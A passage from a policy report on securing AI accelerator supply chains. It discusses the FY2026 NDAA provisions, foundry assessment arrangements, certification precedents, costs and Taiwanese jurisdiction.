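Section 1513 of the 2026 act comes closest to addressing AI hardware (AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Defense Department must write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI systems it acquires, then require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host these systems to follow it. The framework must cover counterfeit parts and tampering, and its strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

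The act does not say whether an accelerator counts as part of an AI system. Its definition includes "all associated components" and lists code, model weights, data and software, but not chips. The department could reasonably include the accelerators that run a military model. The duty would then fall on the AI laboratory or cloud company with the contract. Nvidia and TSMC would have no duty under the act unless they held such a contract, so the contractor would have to negotiate with them for the evidence.

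This could still help commercial users. A laboratory that obtained a design review of the GB300 for its military work would also have that chip in its commercial data centers, and Nvidia might prefer to offer all its customers one set of terms.

Progress may be slow because Congress set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) gives June 16, 2026 as the date for a status report to Congress. The law firm also notes that the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors began with the 2020 defense act and became final only in autumn 2025. The 2026 act requires the department to weigh the benefits of any new rule against how much it would slow AI development, and contractors could cite this requirement to oppose a rule.

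The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two related provisions. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI the department uses, and this policy too must address counterfeit parts. A review of current practice was due by August 31, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs NSA to identify weaknesses in the AI supply chain that a hostile state could use for theft or sabotage. If NSA publishes the resulting guidance, private buyers could use it in negotiations, but chipmakers would not have to follow it.

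### Sharing evidence without sharing secrets

A buyer does not need TSMC's machine settings. It needs to know whether someone competent has looked at them and found anything suspicious. Four arrangements could provide this:

| Arrangement | What the buyer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An independent assessor inside the fab | A conclusion, with any unexplained events | The buyer has to trust the assessor |
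| A pass-or-fail statement from the foundry | One answer for each lot | The foundry is judging itself |
| Signed manufacturing records | A digital fingerprint of the records, which stay at the fab | False entries get a valid signature too |
| One assessment for many buyers | The same report as everyone else | A mistake misleads every buyer |

Suppose one lot of GB300 wafers had an unexplained 31-hour delay, like the radio chips in the earlier example. An assessor could investigate it inside the fab, using the fab's records, including those for other customers' lots. The assessor might then report to the buyer that the lot had one long delay, which a routine repair explained, without any settings or customer names leaving the fab.

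The Trusted Foundry already has resident assessors, and section 805 of the 2026 act provides a suitable form of contract. It lets the department accept access to repair data "on a non-deliverable basis", meaning that the department may consult the data while the contractor keeps it. The section applies to major weapons, not chip factories, but a cloud company could ask for similar terms. Briefing Papers reports that Congress dropped stronger "right to repair" provisions after manufacturers objected that they might lose intellectual property. A law forcing foundries to hand over process data would probably meet the same objection.

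A pass-or-fail statement is the easiest for a foundry to accept, but the buyer would learn nothing about the 31-hour delay if the foundry had judged it harmless. The foundry could add a short list of unexplained events so the buyer would know which wafers to examine.

With signed records, each machine would sign its log entry as it finished a step. When the lot shipped, the fab would send the buyer a digital fingerprint of the complete log. If one of the accelerators behaved unexpectedly three years later, an assessor could compare the stored log with the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it. This would cost little and reveal almost nothing. But it wouldn't catch a technician who fed a machine false information during production, because the machine would sign the false entry as usual.

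A shared assessment suits a mass-produced accelerator because its buyers all want the same questions answered. Coleman's panel warned federal agencies not to ask for different data in different formats, and the same advice applies to cloud companies. If Nvidia chose and paid the assessor, the assessor would have a reason to be lenient, so the buyers might do better to choose the assessor themselves and pay for it through a small fee per accelerator.

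Nvidia could also build some of the evidence into the chip. Coleman's panel suggested "canary" structures, which independently check some critical manufacturing steps, along with sensors and self-tests that run while the chip is in use. A buyer could take readings from all its accelerators without asking TSMC for anything. These features only help against the kinds of change the designers anticipated.

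### What chipmakers already accept from outside reviewers

Commercial companies pay for outside reviews when their customers require them. Coleman names three standards that could serve as models: Common Criteria for the security of computer products, ISO 26262 for the safety of car electronics, and SAE 21434 for the cybersecurity of cars.

Under Common Criteria, a company states what its product protects against. A licensed laboratory tests that claim and reports to a national authority, which issues the certificate. The company pays for the evaluation. Other member countries recognize many of the certificates, so the company does not need a separate review for each market. Chips for bank cards and passports commonly go through this process. The laboratory reads confidential design documents, and reviewers visit the places where the chips are designed and made. TSMC has had some of its fabs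 certified this way, so it already lets outsiders check its security when enough customers need it.

The car industry handles safety more through contracts. Carmakers want a documented argument that a chip's failures will not endanger anyone, and the chip company often hires an outside assessor to review it. Nvidia has done this for its automotive processors. The documents resemble the assurance cases that Coleman's panel recommended. The chip company cannot know every car its chip will go into, so it lists its assumptions about how the chip will be used, and the carmaker checks them.

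An AI buyer could ask for the same treatment, starting with a confidential design review. But neither an ISO 26262 review nor a Common Criteria review checks the records of each lot, so nobody would spot the 31-hour delay. ISO 26262 deals with accidents, and a Common Criteria visit to a fab is closer to DMEA's accreditation, because it checks procedures for access and scrap. Reviewing lot records would be a new service, and the foundry would have to agree to it separately.

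### What it would cost

The only published cost figures are for a classified overlay, which an accelerator buyer probably doesn't need. Coleman's panel had seen estimates ranging from $200 million to $5 billion and called them "not credible without analysis and justification".

The figures still help show who could afford such a system. If the AI company alone paid for it, the overlay would add between $2,000 and $50,000 to the price of each of its 100,000 accelerators, which cost perhaps $40,000 each. Spread over five million accelerators, the overlay would add between $40 and $1,000 to each, or at most 2.5 percent of the price.

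An assessor model should be much cheaper, because the fab would keep its staff and machines. Twenty assessors at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or $1.20 per accelerator if they covered five million accelerators in that time. The fab's engineers would also have to answer questions, and the fab might charge heavily for their time. Nobody knows the actual cost, and a trial on a few commercial lots would be a better guide than another estimate.

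### Jurisdiction, paperwork and delay

American courts can enforce a contract against Nvidia or TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, but most of the masks and packaging are in Taiwan. Taiwan punishes people who pass certain chipmaking secrets abroad without permission, and its list of protected technologies includes processes at 14 nm and below. An assessor would therefore want the Taiwanese government's consent, and the records should probably stay in Taiwan. Section 224 allows for such cooperation, since Congress wanted allied suppliers to help write the standards and to remain in the supply base.

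Certification can also become a formality. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The flaw was accidental, but expert reviewers had still missed it. Buyers could test the assessors by having the fab add a few harmless but suspicious events to its records, then counting how many the assessors reported. Without such a test, a company could learn to produce the right documents and nobody would find out whether the review works.

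Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for most defense programs. Nvidia releases a new accelerator design about once a year, so an 18-month review would end after the next design had gone on sale. Buyers are unlikely to wait. They could accept the accelerators during the review and keep the most sensitive models off any lot with an unexplained event.

The money might also do more good elsewhere. Firmware is an obvious place for an accelerator buyer to start, because the buyer can check it without TSMC's help.

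Packaging records should come next. Sharing them would reveal something about TSMC's yields, but very little about how it makes a transistor. A confidential review of Nvidia's design would cost more and take longer to negotiate. The fab's machine settings are the hardest records to get, and they cover one of the stages that Coleman's panel considered safest, so a buyer with limited bargaining power should leave them until last.
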